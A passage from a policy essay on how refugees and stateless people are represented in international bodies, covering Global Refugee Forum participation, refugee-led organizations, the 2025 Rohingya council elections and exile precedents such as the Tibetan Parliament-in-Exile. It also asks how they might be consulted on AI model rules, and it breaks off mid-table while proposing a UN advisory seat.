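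Refugee participation is still in the first stage. UNHCR counts national refugee advisory bodies in nine countries, under 5 per cent of UN members. The seven governments that brought advisers in 2025 are all wealthy. Most refugees live in low- and middle-income countries, and a norm about refugees would be weak if their main host countries did not follow it. Brazil and Uganda, both host countries, brought refugee advisers in 2023 but are not on the list for 2025.

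There is better evidence that expectations have changed inside the refugee system. In 2019 few people would have been surprised by a panel about refugees that included none, but in 2025 no official side event held one. The Chile Declaration's wording is also much stronger than the Compact's promise to explore the matter. "Emerging" therefore seems a fair description of practice at the Compact's meetings and in parts of Latin America, East Africa and the rich resettlement countries.

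Refugee participation under the Compact does not yet extend to AI policy, since the Co-Chairs' summary of the AI Dialogue left out refugees and stateless people. Some governments take part in both processes, but different ministries usually handle them, and a practice in one does not automatically spread to the other.

### Visas, money, language and late invitations

Of the 330 people with lived experience who registered for the Progress Review, 70 did not attend. UNHCR lists visas, travel documents and personal reasons among the causes, but does not say how many people each affected. UNHCR had worked with the Swiss mission's visa section to prevent such problems, but R-SEAT reports that several invited people still met delays or refusals.

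Late invitations make visa problems worse. A refugee may need a new travel document before she can apply for a visa, and she may have to avoid a transit country where she would be in danger. R-SEAT recommends six months' notice and more regional events, so that participation depends less on getting to Geneva.

NGOs and refugee-led organizations paid for about 60 participants in addition to those UNHCR sponsored. The rest paid for themselves or had their costs covered by whoever invited them. Travel is also easier to fund than the work of following a pledge for four years. Many refugee-led organizations cannot meet donors' registration rules, so they lack the steady income that work requires. One person who had helped develop a pledge told R-SEAT that the money expected for it had never arrived.

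Interpreters worked in the plenary and the official side events, but most other gatherings were in English. One participant spent much of the week accompanying a Spanish-speaking colleague who could follow the speeches but not the conversations between speeches, where people make contacts and arrange funding. The training before the event was available in Arabic, English, French and Spanish.

Newcomers found the process hard to understand even in their own language. R-SEAT reports that 71 per cent of the 52 people who answered a survey after the training felt better prepared, and 29 per cent still did not feel fully prepared. Interviewees described the pledge system as opaque and were unsure how anyone tracked progress. Keeping experienced participants helps with this but leaves fewer places for new people. In UNHCR's survey, 87 per cent wanted a mixture of experienced and new participants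 in 2027.

### AI at the Progress Review, and a possible pledge

AI came up at the Progress Review, at a side event on protecting displaced people online. A refugee advocate on the panel argued that refugee-led and diaspora groups already correct false information and translate urgent messages, and should have a part in digital governance strategies. The advocate later reported that short sessions and competing events had limited the discussion. Switzerland pledged 500,000 Swiss francs for digital protection. The Global Refugee Statement, which set out refugees' common priorities, did not mention AI.

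The advocate's argument comes close to the question of what AI should value, since correcting false information about refugees requires somebody to decide what counts as false. But according to UNHCR's summary, the event's main concerns were internet access, hate speech and misinformation. These concerns involve protecting refugees from technology or providing them with it, and don't include who writes the rules for an AI model.

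Companies can make pledges, so the pledge system could cover those rules too. At the 2027 Forum, an AI developer could pledge to consult displaced and stateless people before it next revised its model's rules on asylum, nationality and persecuted minorities, and could name a refugee-led organization as co-lead. The Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar could then take part through a local group without going to Geneva, and the company would have to report in its updates whether it had kept the pledge.

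Such a pledge would need to fit the Compact's objectives. Refugee self-reliance is the closest, because people use chatbots to look for work and legal information. The company would write its own progress reports, and the only penalty for doing nothing would be embarrassment at the next Progress Review. That review will presumably be in 2029, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

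## Refugee-led organizations and whom they represent

An AI company that wanted to consult displaced people through organizations they run themselves could choose from many. *How to finance refugee leadership* (Sturridge, Girling-Morris and colleagues, 2025) checked aid funding records against a list of more than 800 refugee-led organizations, and many small groups are probably not on any list. Most of these organizations exist to teach, feed or advise people, and few hold elections. They know far more about refugees' lives than the company does, but they can seldom show that the people they speak about gave them permission to do so.

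### From camp schools to global networks

UNHCR's *List of endorsing organizations joint refugee statement GRF 2023* (2024) includes a Rohingya girls' school in Bangladesh, a committee in Malaysia of refugees from Myanmar's Kachin minority, and the Middle Eastern branch of a worldwide network. A camp association may be a few teachers with a shelter to meet in. City organizations tend to be larger and, where the law allows, registered. Regional networks link such groups across borders. One of them, the Asia Pacific Network of Refugees, wants to fund refugee-led organizations directly, according to the Global Compact on Refugees (2024) website.

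The Global Refugee-led Network grew out of a meeting of more than 80 refugee leaders in Geneva in June 2018. Its *Who We Are* describes a steering committee of 18 people, three from each of six regions, but not how each region picks its three. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, looked into the selection process around 2022 and found no more information.

Stateless people have a newer body, the Global Movement Against Statelessness, launched in 2024. The Movement's *Our Structure* describes an interim core group of 14, half of whom have been stateless. The Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion, an NGO, runs the secretariat, and the Movement was still consulting on its permanent structure.

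| Type | How it gets its leaders | Who pays | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp association | Usually the founders, occasionally a vote | Volunteers, gifts and small grants | Members can leave, and the camp authorities can close it |
| City organization | Usually the founder, with a board if it is registered | Foundations, NGOs and supporters abroad | The board, if it is independent of the founder |
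| Regional network | Usually people from member organizations | Foundations, NGOs and some governments | Member organizations, if the rules let them |
| Global Refugee-led Network | Three people from each region, by an unclear method | Backers include four governments, the IKEA Foundation and Oxfam | Unclear |
| Global Movement Against Statelessness | An interim group, until it settles its structure | An NGO provides the secretariat, and a working group raises funds | Undecided |

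Refugees who dislike an organization's leaders can usually only stay away from it. That may be enough in Kampala, where another group is a bus ride away, but a mother in a camp with one refugee-run school will put up with a head teacher she doesn't trust.

### Why some organizations gain recognition

*The Global Governed?* (Pincock, Betts and Easton-Calabria, 2020) is the main field study of these groups. It compares Kampala with the Nakivale settlement in Uganda, and Nairobi with the Kakuma camp in Kenya. Using these four sites made it possible to see whether organizations fared differently under two governments, and in places where aid agencies had more or less control over daily life.

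Pincock and colleagues found refugees providing help in all four places, often with hardly any outside support. Aid agencies had programmes for engaging with refugees, but tended to use refugee groups for tasks such as teaching people about hygiene. The researchers attribute this to a top-down system that favours large, established organizations, and to a lasting belief that refugees need help and cannot provide it. Groups needed audited accounts to become UN partners, but could not afford an audit without the income that partners receive.

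A few organizations did well anyway, mostly by bypassing the UN system. Their leaders found foundations and supporters abroad, which took good English, an internet connection and skill at explaining the work to strangers. These are useful, but they are little evidence of whether other refugees support the leader. A company looking for a refugee-led partner would probably find the same few organizations first, for the same reasons.

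The study has limits. Its fieldwork is more than six years old and took place in Uganda and Kenya, where refugees can at least form organizations. In Bangladesh, refugee-led organizations could not gain legal recognition in 2025, which kept them from receiving funds or becoming partners of aid agencies, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026). Even an excellent Rohingya organization with a gifted leader would have been blocked by this lack of recognition.

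### How much money reaches them

Sturridge and colleagues traced $49 million to refugee-led organizations in 2024, up from $22.3 million in 2022. Part of the rise came from a single private gift of $12 million and from the researchers having more sources the second time. Funders who appear in both years gave just under $5 million more. Nine UN refugee response plans received $4.7 billion in 2024, almost a hundred times the amount traced to refugee-led organizations.

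Refugee-led organizations receive an even smaller share of all humanitarian funding. *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026) reports that local and national bodies of every kind, including governments, received 9.5 per cent of international humanitarian funding in 2024, or about $3.6 billion. That implies a total of about $38 billion, of which refugee-led organizations received roughly one dollar in every 770. The comparison is rough because the $49 million includes some development aid. It is also incomplete because only 29 of the 82 funders whom Sturridge and colleagues surveyed sent full data, and Australia was the only government to reply. Even if the true figure were five times higher, the share would still be under 1 per cent.

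Private funders gave $25.4 million of the total and governments $1.2 million. The researchers could not identify the original source of the other $22.4 million. The Hilton Foundation, an American funder, supplied 46 per cent of the money traceable in 2022, according to its own report, *The Failure to Fund Refugee-Led Organizations*. By withdrawing funds, its trustees could have closed more refugee-led organizations than refugees could have closed by voting.

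After the aid cuts of 2025, some Ugandan organizations lost up to 80 per cent of their funding overnight, and 60 per cent of Venezuelan ones reportedly shut down. The average grant in 2024 was only $35,000, and Pearson and Rieger found that grants get shorter as they pass through intermediaries. An organization that depends on such grants has no staff to spare to read a model specification, so a company that asks for comments without paying for them will hear mainly from groups that already have money.

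Funding can also distance leaders from the people they serve. One East African refugee leader told Sturridge and colleagues about being angry that groups had turned themselves into "mini-NGOs", with national offices and staff to write reports, to qualify for international funds. The leader said donors then withdrew the funds without warning. The Global Statelessness Fund, which is allied to the Movement, tries to avoid this by giving unrestricted money to groups led by stateless people and to other groups, including unregistered ones. By November 2025 it had committed $3.35 million to 56 initiatives in 29 countries, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network. The average was about $60,000 per initiative, with some of the money spread over several years.

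### Camp elections in Bangladesh, 2018 to 2025

An election seems the obvious way for refugees to choose who speaks for them. The Rohingya in Bangladesh have tried two kinds.

In June 2018, Shalbagan became the first of 30 new camps to elect leaders. Marie Claire's *Rohingya Women Aren't Just Refugees—They're Leaders* reported that UNHCR and an aid organization ran the vote and that women won half of the 12 seats. A year later, refugees in the older Nayapara camp elected committees for its 49 blocks. The ISCG (2019), the group that coordinates aid agencies in Cox's Bazar, reported that 85 per cent of eligible women voted, compared with 74 per cent of men. These elections have been suspended since 2020.

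The second kind began in mid-July 2025, when a group of Rohingya leaders obtained the government's permission to form a body that would speak for their people abroad. According to Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Refugees Launch Historic Internal Elections to Form Rights Body*, the process worked like this:

1. Organizers divided the camps into eight zones and the residents into 14 categories, such as teachers, imams, women leaders and businesspeople.
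2. Each category nominated 20 to 30 people, who chose two to five delegates from among themselves.
3. These delegates were to produce about 500 councillors, and the councillors a central committee of 30 to 40 members with a three-year term.

Rohingya Khobor, a Rohingya news site, says voting began on a Tuesday, which was 15 July, while the Dhaka Tribune says 16 July. The process ended in August with five presidents, who take six-month turns in office. The new body, the United Council of Rohang (or United Council of Rohingya), held its inauguration on 23 October.

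| | Nayapara, July 2019 | United Council, July and August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electorate | 10,330 eligible refugees in one camp | About 3,500 nominated people across the camps |
| Voters | 8,280 (80 per cent) | More than 3,000, according to AFP |
| Women | 45 per cent of those elected | One of the five presidents |
| UN role | UN agencies supported camp elections at the time | None |

If the figures for 2025 are right, about 85 per cent of the nominated voters took part, but they made up only 0.3 per cent of the 1.17 million Rohingya in the camps. More than twice as many people voted in Nayapara alone in 2019. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2019 vote was for block committees, which have a smaller job than a council that hopes to address the UN, but the bigger job would seem to require more voters.

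The Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar belonged to one of the 14 categories, so she could have taken part in the process if someone had nominated her. Without a nomination, she might have heard about it only after it ended.

### The authorities' part in the 2025 vote

The Bangladeshi commissioner for refugees said that officials would attend "only as observers". The journalist Shafiur Rahman disputes this in the Dhaka Tribune's *The Rohingya camp elections* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the process. It includes reports from two voting sites. In a community centre in Teknaf, about 40 voters sat in a room with government officials while police and intelligence staff stood at the door. Only the women's group reportedly used ballot papers. In a second camp, voters came by invitation and filled most places by "mutual understanding", with a secret ballot only if that failed. Women were 17 of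 roughly 150 voters in the Teknaf area.

Rahman also reports that residents of the two registered camps, including Nayapara, the camp with the best record of voting, refused to host the vote. But Rohingya Vision's *The Founding of the United Council of Rohang (UCR)* (2025), which celebrates the new body, claims that the process covered all 33 camps.

More cautious observers share some of Rahman's doubts. UNHCR (2025) said the process "lacked inclusivity", though it hoped the result would be stronger Rohingya leadership. An International Crisis Group analyst told AFP that the authorities appeared to have controlled the elections closely (Arab News, *Rohingya refugees hope new leaders can pave a path home*, 2025). UNHCR had called the vote an election in August, but in its report on 2025 it wrote that refugees in Bangladesh "could not elect leaders", so it evidently did not count the vote as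 one.

The Bangladeshi government had its own reasons for wanting a Rohingya council. Its foreign affairs adviser admitted in November 2024 that Bangladesh had prevented Rohingya leaders from emerging, and that criminals had filled the gap. In August 2025 the national security adviser linked the camp process to a UN conference the following month. He said the Rohingya were not UN members, so "someone has to take their voice". Yet more than 100 other Rohingya attended the government's own conference on the Rohingya that August, and the five new presidents did not.

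The case for the Council rests on what its members have done with it since. When an AFP reporter visited in December, more than a dozen people were waiting outside its office with complaints, some about torture and others about losing small amounts of gold they had carried when they fled. Their willingness to wait suggests that they didn't regard the Council as a sham. Rohingya Khobor's *Leadership Change Announced in United Council of Rohingya* (2026) reports that the first handover between presidents took place on schedule in April 2026, and the next is due on 23 October. A teacher who helped with the voting said that the system was not perfect, "but it is ours". That is a reasonable position given what the authorities allow, but it doesn't make 3,500 people a representative electorate for more than a million.

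### Rivals and reprisals

Several bodies besides the United Council claim to speak for the Rohingya. The Arakan Rohingya National Council announced its formation on 13 July 2025, two or three days before the camp voting began. Rahman's *Arakan Rohingya National Council faces credibility test at outset* describes at least two competitors, the Rohingya Consultative Council and the Arakan Rohingya National Congress. The leader of the Congress complained that the National Council had copied the Congress's name. A Rohingya minister in Myanmar's opposition government refused to deal with the National Council, but he was also a key figure in the Consultative Council. One young man said that two of the groups contacted him every day to recruit him.

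These quarrels are partly over who gets invited to New York and partly over how close Rohingya leaders should be to the Bangladeshi government. Rahman argues that the National Council defends Bangladesh's policies. A young man from Teknaf told him that the council's ties to the Bangladeshi authorities made many refugees fear it would put outside interests first, while an elder complained only that it had never consulted them. A journalist chose these two people to quote, so their comments can't show how common such opinions are.

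Other groups divide along ethnic lines. Refugees from Myanmar in Malaysia have long organized by ethnicity, which is why the Kachin there have their own committee. At a side event of the 2025 Progress Review, a speaker for refugee-led organizations was a man from an association of Hazaras, an Afghan minority whom the Taliban have persecuted. He would be a good person to ask how an AI model should describe attacks on Hazaras, but an Afghan refugee from another community might describe the same war differently. A company that consults Afghan refugees through one association has chosen one community's account over another's, probably without realizing it.

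Refugees who speak up also risk being killed. Mohib Ullah led the best-known Rohingya organization in the camps and helped organize a 2019 rally where refugees said they would return to Myanmar only with full rights and safety. Afterwards the authorities shut down many organizations, and the United Council's first president says many organizers were detained. Gunmen killed Mohib Ullah in 2021. Armed groups still operate in the camps, although UNHCR recorded 29 per cent fewer killings and serious assaults in 2025 than in 2024.

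Violence affects who is left to consult. The people willing to lead may live abroad or be protected by an armed group or an official, while others have good reason to keep quiet. A company that publicly names the refugees it consulted, even just to be open about its methods, could put them in danger.

### Saward and the test of acceptance

Critics of refugee-led organizations say that their leaders are self-selected and tend to be educated, English-speaking men, often resettled in a rich country. This is partly true. The Global Refugee-led Network began with people who could get to Geneva. Najeeba Wazefadost, who heads the Asia Pacific Network of Refugees, is a woman, but she is also a former refugee with a degree in medical science. According to Participedia, others frequently questioned the legitimacy of the Global Refugee-led Network's representatives when they helped with a UNHCR report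 on measuring progress under the Compact.

Defenders of refugee-led organizations reply that nobody applies this test to the other participants. The poor do not elect Oxfam's trustees, and several governments with seats at the UN have never won a free election. Refugee leaders made a similar complaint about funding to Sturridge and colleagues, saying that donors expect them to prove their worth to a standard few international organizations would accept for themselves. Some refugees may also prefer educated leaders. UN Bangladesh's *Rohingya Perspectives on Pathways to Future* (2025), a report on refugees' opinions, includes a call for the international community to plan the Rohingya's future with "educated Rohingya leaders".

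The double standard is real, but it only shows that the other organizations deserve more scrutiny. Organizations also differ in what they claim. Oxfam usually claims to know about poverty and to work against it, not to be the voice of the poor. A refugee-led organization can say "our members have had these problems with chatbots" as long as its members are honest, but to say "refugees want this rule" it needs some evidence of what refugees want.

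The political theorist Michael Saward offers a way to judge the second kind of claim without requiring an election. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he argued that representation is a claim that somebody makes and others can accept, reject or ignore, rather than a status acquired once at the ballot box. The person making the claim puts forward a speaker, describes the people the speaker stands for, and addresses an audience. The description is always selective. The United Council, for example, presents its presidents to the UN and foreign governments as the voice of a people who want to go home, but the residents of the camps are more varied than that, and some would rather go to Canada.

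Saward judges a claim to represent people by whether they accept it over time, in conditions where they could refuse. A foundation may find a refugee leader impressive, and a ministry may find him convenient, but their approval does not meet this test because neither belongs to the group he claims to represent. The test is a useful correction because refugee leaders' recognition usually depends mostly on outside organizations like these.

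The test is hard to apply in the camps, where silence might mean consent, fear or never having heard of the Council. People who queue outside its office accept it as a place to take complaints, but they may not accept it to speak for them in New York. Residents could say so directly in a confidential survey, if the authorities allowed one. Even if most residents accept the Council, that does little for those who don't. UNHCR reports that most Rohingya prefer to return once it is safe, so the Council could fairly tell an AI company that its model should treat return as the Rohingya's main hope, but a refugee who asks the same model about resettlement still needs a direct answer.

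Pitkin's question of who can replace the speaker still matters. Under Saward's test, people can withdraw their acceptance of a leader, but he may go on attending meetings for years if the hosts keep inviting him. Companies choose whom to invite to discussions of what AI should value, so they could at least ask an organization whom it claims to speak for and how those people could object, and consult its rivals too.

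### Stateless people who never moved

A refugee network would not automatically speak for stateless people, even if its elections were faultless. Most stateless people have never moved, so they would not vote in those elections, and they often want different things. A refugee may need asylum, the right to work in a new country or a safe way home, while a stateless person in Thailand or Côte d'Ivoire is already at home and wants the state to recognize that. UNHCR (2026) notes that people without a nationality struggle to get education, healthcare and jobs. Refugees share these problems, but for stateless people the usual remedy is a change in nationality law or a birth certificate, which resettlement programmes do not provide.

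The interests of refugees and stateless people can conflict. Kuwait claims that many of the stateless Bidun are really foreigners. If a refugee network persuaded an AI company to have its model describe stateless people as a kind of refugee, the model would repeat the claim that the Bidun came from somewhere else to anyone in Kuwait who asked about them. The network might mean well but have no Bidun members to point out the mistake.

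The Global Movement Against Statelessness is better placed to catch such errors. Organizations led by stateless people also hold seats on the advisory committee of the Global Alliance to End Statelessness. But the Movement is small, and it also admits supporters who have a nationality. The Global Statelessness Fund's *Global Movement Against Statelessness* lists nearly 400 members, while UNHCR reports 4.5 million stateless people. In the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *One Year On*, the Movement acknowledges that people with passports and institutional power move freely through international systems that stateless people cannot enter.

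The Movement's members also could not speak for every stateless group. An activist from one country may know nothing about another's nationality law, and a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh has needs that a stateless farmer in Côte d'Ivoire does not. Some stateless people do not know they are stateless, so they are unlikely to join an organization for stateless people or object to what it says about them.

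## Exile parliaments, observer seats and other representation without territory

People without territory have held seats in international bodies for about a century. Some elected a parliament in exile, some gained a place at the United Nations, and some take part in meetings alongside governments. A seat for displaced and stateless people in an AI body would therefore have precedents. But each earlier arrangement required agreement on who the electorate was, how to choose members, who would recognize the seat and what its holders could do, and most ran into trouble on at least one of these points.

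### The Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile

The Dalai Lama fled from Tibet to India in 1959 and re-established his government there. It is now called the Central Tibetan Administration and is based in Dharamsala. Exiles first elected a parliament in 1960, and in 2011 the Dalai Lama handed his remaining political powers to elected leaders. *The Charter of Tibetans-in-Exile* (Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile, 2021) contains the government's rules.

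Because the exiles have no territory, the Charter defines the electorate by descent. Tibetans are citizens wherever they were born and can vote at 18. To register, they need a Green Book, which records their contributions to the Administration. The Charter calls these contributions "voluntary" but also lists them among a citizen's duties. Countries don't have to accept a Green Book at their borders, but the exiles have a list of their own people through it, which few stateless groups have. With the Administration's permission, the organizer of a public-input exercise on AI could draw a sample from that list.

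The Parliament has 45 seats:

| Seats | Who elects them |
|---|---|
| 30 | Tibetans in India, Nepal and Bhutan, with ten seats for each of Tibet's three historic provinces |
| 10 | Monks, nuns and other clergy in those countries, with two seats for each of five religious traditions |
| 2 | Tibetans in North and South America |
| 2 | Tibetans in Europe and Africa |
| 1 | Tibetans in Australasia and the rest of Asia |

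A monk in India can therefore vote for 12 members, his lay neighbour for ten and a Tibetan in Toronto for two. Cheme argues in *Charter vs Time* (2025) that this breaks the Charter's promise of equality, and the registration figures support him. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, reports 56,749 registered voters in South Asia and 34,293 elsewhere in *CTA preliminary election results demonstrate Tibetan commitment to democracy* (2026). That is one seat for about every 1,400 voters in South Asia and one for about every 6,900 elsewhere. One could defend some of the difference because the Administration runs settlements and schools in South Asia, so its decisions affect people there more, but a factor of almost five is hard to justify.

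The 2026 Tibetan exile election had two rounds, on 1 February and 26 April. According to the Office of Tibet's *Election Commission Declares Elected Members of 18th Tibetan Parliament in Exile* (2026), 1,737 election officers ran 309 polling stations in 27 countries and opened another 31 for people who spend the winter selling sweaters away from their settlements. In the first round, 51,140 of the 91,073 registered voters took part, and Penpa Tsering won re-election as Sikyong, the political leader. Only 41,638 voted in the second round, a turnout of 46 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in 2021. *EC Announces Final Results of 2026 Tibetan Parliamentary Election Amid Lower Turnout* (Chokyi, 2026) reports two explanations, that the leadership race was already over and that some voters were disillusioned.

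Observers from the Asian Network for Free Elections found the election organized and credible, according to the International Campaign for Tibet, which ran the mission with them. They watched only the second round, and only in India. The worst problem was in the first round, in Nepal. Tibetan Review's *As Tibetans vote for their 18th parliament in exile* (2026) reports that the election commission found serious violations at a polling station in Kathmandu, including people who had cast several votes each, some more than 100. The commission cancelled second-round voting there, reversed that decision, and then accepted local officials' view that they could not hold a vote.

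The lost vote mattered to a settlement that had more than 2,000 registered voters, according to Phayul's *CTA apex court rejects two Nepal-based monasteries’ writ petition* (2026), but it probably did not change who leads the Administration. Penpa Tsering won outright because he had more than 60 per cent of first-round votes. By my simplest calculation, which removes only votes for him, the commission would have had to discard more than 1,300 to bring him below that threshold.

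Voters from the settlement took the commission to the Administration's supreme court. In late June the court dismissed the case because the dispute was already before an Indian court, as Nyidon reported in *CTA apex court dismisses Case No. 22*. The Charter requires the Administration's laws to comply with those of its host countries, so an exile institution can settle a dispute only until someone takes it to a court whose rulings police can enforce.

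Nationality now also affects where some Tibetans can vote and stand in elections to their parliament-in-exile. Tenzin Khedup is a Canadian citizen who lives in a Tibetan settlement in India, on a card that lets him stay there indefinitely. According to Nyidon's *TSJC holds first hearing of Case No. 23*, he wanted to stand for one of the provincial seats and sued when the commission excluded him. Phayul's *Apex court rules Tibetan-Canadian citizen ineligible to vote or contest from India-Nepal-Bhutan* (2026) reports that he lost in October.

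No state recognizes the Administration as the government of Tibet, and it has no seat at the UN. The Tribune's *Tibetan parliament in exile elects two additional election commissioners* reports that Beijing refuses to recognize it at all. The electorate is also small and probably shrinking. The Migration Policy Institute reports that the number of Tibetan refugees in India, Nepal and Bhutan fell from about 150,000 in the 1990s to just above 100,000. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of Tibetans living under Chinese rule at about six million. None of them can vote in these elections, although under the Charter the Administration represents them too.

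Even so, the Parliament answers Pitkin's first two questions better than any refugee-led organization described so far. An AI company that asked it how a model should describe Tibet would hear from representatives whom tens of thousands of exiles elected and can replace in 2031. The company would have no duty to listen, and it would hear only the exiles' view.

### Myanmar's National Unity Government and the Rohingya

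In April 2021, members of parliament whom the army had removed in its February coup set up Myanmar's National Unity Government. It works partly abroad and partly in areas of the country that the army does not control. Its mandate comes from the general election of November 2020, which weakens its claim to represent the Rohingya, because the authorities had barred most of them from voting or standing.

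In June 2021 the new government issued a policy that called the Rohingya by their name and promised to replace the 1982 citizenship law, which had left most of them stateless. In 2023 it made Aung Kyaw Moe, a Rohingya activist, deputy minister for human rights, though he was appointed rather than elected. Whether the government can keep its promise depends on who controls the land. The Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force with its own plans, has taken most of Rakhine State, where the Rohingya in Bangladesh come from.

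Few foreign governments have formally recognized the National Unity Government, but it has benefited because Myanmar's ambassador to the UN, whom the elected government had appointed before the coup, sided against the army and kept his seat. He stayed because the General Assembly's Credentials Committee, which decides who may occupy a country's seat, repeatedly deferred its decision. The International Court of Justice, however, let the army's representatives appear for Myanmar when it heard the country's objections in the genocide case in 2022.

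A company or UN official could thus find that the ambassador, the deputy minister and an army envoy all have some claim to speak for the Rohingya teacher in Cox's Bazar, although she voted for none of them.

### From the PLO to the State of Palestine

In October 1974 the Arab states recognized the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as the sole legitimate representative of the Palestinian people. The next month the UN General Assembly voted 95 to 17 to invite it to take part as an observer. The PLO could attend sessions and speak, but not vote.

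The Palestine Liberation Organization governed no territory and had not been elected, so it relied on outside recognition for its standing as a representative. Its parliament, the Palestinian National Council, was supposed to include refugees as well as people in the West Bank and Gaza, but for decades armed factions, unions and other groups negotiated its membership.

The Assembly raised the seat's status in stages:

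1. In 1988 it replaced the name "Palestine Liberation Organization" with "Palestine".
2. In 1998 it let the delegation join the general debate and co-sponsor some resolutions.
3. In 2012 it made Palestine a non-member observer state, by 138 votes to 9. This helped Palestine join treaties, including the one that set up the International Criminal Court.
4. In 2024 it seated the delegation among the member states and let it submit proposals, still without a vote.

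The 2012 change worried some supporters of the refugees. In a 2011 legal opinion, Guy Goodwin-Gill, an authority on refugee law, warned that Palestinians outside the territory could lose their voice if a state took the PLO's place at the UN. Elections for the Palestinian Authority, which runs parts of the West Bank, had never included them. The 2012 resolution therefore stated that it did not affect the PLO's role as representative of the Palestinian people, which protected the refugees' formal position but gave them no vote.

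Using the seat has also depended on access to New York. The United States refused Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, a visa in 1988, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused visas to President Mahmoud Abbas and other officials, and Abbas spoke by video. Because even an observer state cannot be sure that the host country will admit its president, a stateless member of an AI body should have a right to take part remotely from the start.

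### Observers that represent no people

The Sovereign Order of Malta is a Catholic order that lost its island to Napoleon in 1798 and now runs hospitals and relief work. It has some 13,500 members, issues its own passports and has diplomatic relations with more than 110 states. The General Assembly made it an observer in 1994, the same year as the federation of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The International Committee of the Red Cross had become an observer in 1990, mainly because the Geneva Conventions give it duties in wartime.

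None of these three bodies answers to the people it helps. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a governing assembly of Swiss citizens who choose their own successors. The UN General Assembly recognized all three for their humanitarian work, which makes them trustees in the same sense as UNHCR, though more independent of governments.

A global refugee organization would not normally qualify for observer status at the UN General Assembly, which decided in December 1994 to limit new observers to states and intergovernmental organizations. The Assembly made exceptions for the International Olympic Committee in 2009 and the International Chamber of Commerce in 2016. It could make another for a refugee organization, but only if enough governments proposed it and voted for it.

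### Shared seats for Indigenous peoples

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues gives half its seats to people whom governments do not nominate. The UN's Economic and Social Council created it in 2000 to advise on subjects such as culture, health and human rights. It has 16 members, who serve for three years as independent experts:

- Governments nominate eight, and the Council elects them.
- The Council's president appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organizations and governments.

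The president chooses the members for the eight indigenous seats, normally from names put forward by indigenous organizations. The organizations arrange their proposals by seven regions of their own instead of the UN's usual regional groups. One of these regions is the Arctic, which includes both the Inuit and the Saami even though several states lie between them.

Indigenous organizations can also attend the Forum as observers without the accreditation that other NGOs need, and a UN fund helps some of their representatives travel. These two measures probably bring in more people than the eight seats do. The Forum's main weakness is that neither governments nor UN agencies have to follow its recommendations.

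The Arctic Council, which eight states founded in 1996, goes further by making six Indigenous organizations permanent participants, with a right to full consultation before the states decide. They take part in meetings and can propose subjects for discussion. Decisions still need only the agreement of the eight states, and the founding declaration requires that there be fewer permanent participants than states.

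Each organization chooses its own delegates, so the state members have no say in who comes. A government can still interfere with an organization at home. In 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended RAIPON, the association that represents the Indigenous peoples of the Russian North. RAIPON reopened the following year under a leader closer to the government. It kept its seat throughout, but it was no longer clear whether it represented Indigenous peoples or the government.

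### Refugees in the League of Nations

The closest and oldest precedent is the League of Nations' work with Russian refugees. In 1921 the League appointed the Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen as High Commissioner for these refugees, and a Soviet decree soon stripped hundreds of thousands of them of their nationality. Private organizations, including some run by refugees, advised his office through a committee. When the Nansen International Office took over the work in 1931, its governing body included refugees such as the Russian lawyer Jacob Rubinstein.

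Refugees also did work that states normally do. In Paris, Vasily Maklakov, whom Russia's Provisional Government had sent as ambassador in 1917, ran an office that certified refugees' identity and family status. Émigré lawyers helped draft the 1933 refugee convention, an early binding treaty on refugees' rights that fewer than ten states ratified. Tristan Harley, who later worked on the Independent Declaration, traced these contributions in *Refugee Participation Revisited* (2021).

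The participants were mostly former diplomats, lawyers and relief workers, and they were effective partly because they already knew how governments worked. Émigré organizations nominated them, and ordinary refugees, such as one driving a taxi in Paris, had little influence on the choice.

The Soviet Union joined the League in 1934 and objected to help for its exiled opponents. The Nansen Office closed at the end of 1938, and the League's plan for a successor office reportedly even barred refugees and former refugees from the staff. A Rohingya seat could face similar opposition from the first day, because Myanmar is already a member of the UN.

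### The precedents side by side

| Precedent | Who chooses the members | Who recognizes the seat | What it allows | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile | Registered exiles | The exiles, but no state | Laws and a budget for the exile administration | Falling turnout, host-country law, no vote inside Tibet |
| National Unity Government | Its authority comes from the voters of 2020, who included few Rohingya | Few states formally | Informal diplomacy, and an allied ambassador at the UN | Limited control of territory |
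| PLO, later Palestine | Factions and unions, for most of its history | The General Assembly | Speaking and, later, submitting proposals | Visa refusals, and doubts about who represents refugees |
| Order of Malta and the Red Cross bodies | Their own members or member societies | The General Assembly | Attending and speaking | The 1994 limit on new observers |
| Permanent Forum | Governments for half, and the Council's president for half | The Economic and Social Council | Advice | Nobody has to follow it |
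| Arctic Council participants | Six Indigenous organizations | Eight Arctic states | Full consultation, but no part in the final decision | Pressure from a home government |
| League refugee bodies | Émigré organizations and League officials | The League's member states | Advice, and seats on a governing body | Soviet opposition and the closure of the office |

Exile bodies are seldom both elected and recognized. The Tibetans have the best electoral system in the table but no seat at the UN, while the PLO got its seat without an election. Governments seem to grant seats for political reasons or because a body is useful to them, and to consider its internal democracy later or not at all.

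### A seat in a UN AI body, step by step

The Permanent Forum is the best model for a new seat because it doesn't require a single organization to speak for everybody. The General Assembly could use its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to attach a 16-member advisory group on displacement and statelessness to the AI Dialogue, though nobody has proposed such a group at the UN.

Creating it would require a majority of states in the Assembly to agree. The Permanent Forum took seven years to create after a 1993 world conference suggested it, and Indigenous delegates had been coming to Geneva since the 1970s. A decision in 2027 would be very fast by comparison.

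The group would advise the Dialogue's Co-Chairs before they summarized governments' views. To avoid the Permanent Forum's main weakness, the resolution should require the Co-Chairs to publish a reply to each recommendation, though they could still reject all of the recommendations.

States would nominate the eight members of the government half, and the Assembly would elect them. Host states such as Bangladesh would have a good claim to some of these places.

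**Dividing the other half.** Eight seats in strict proportion to numbers would leave stateless people with none:

| Group | People | Proportional share of eight seats | A fairer division |
|---|---|---|---|
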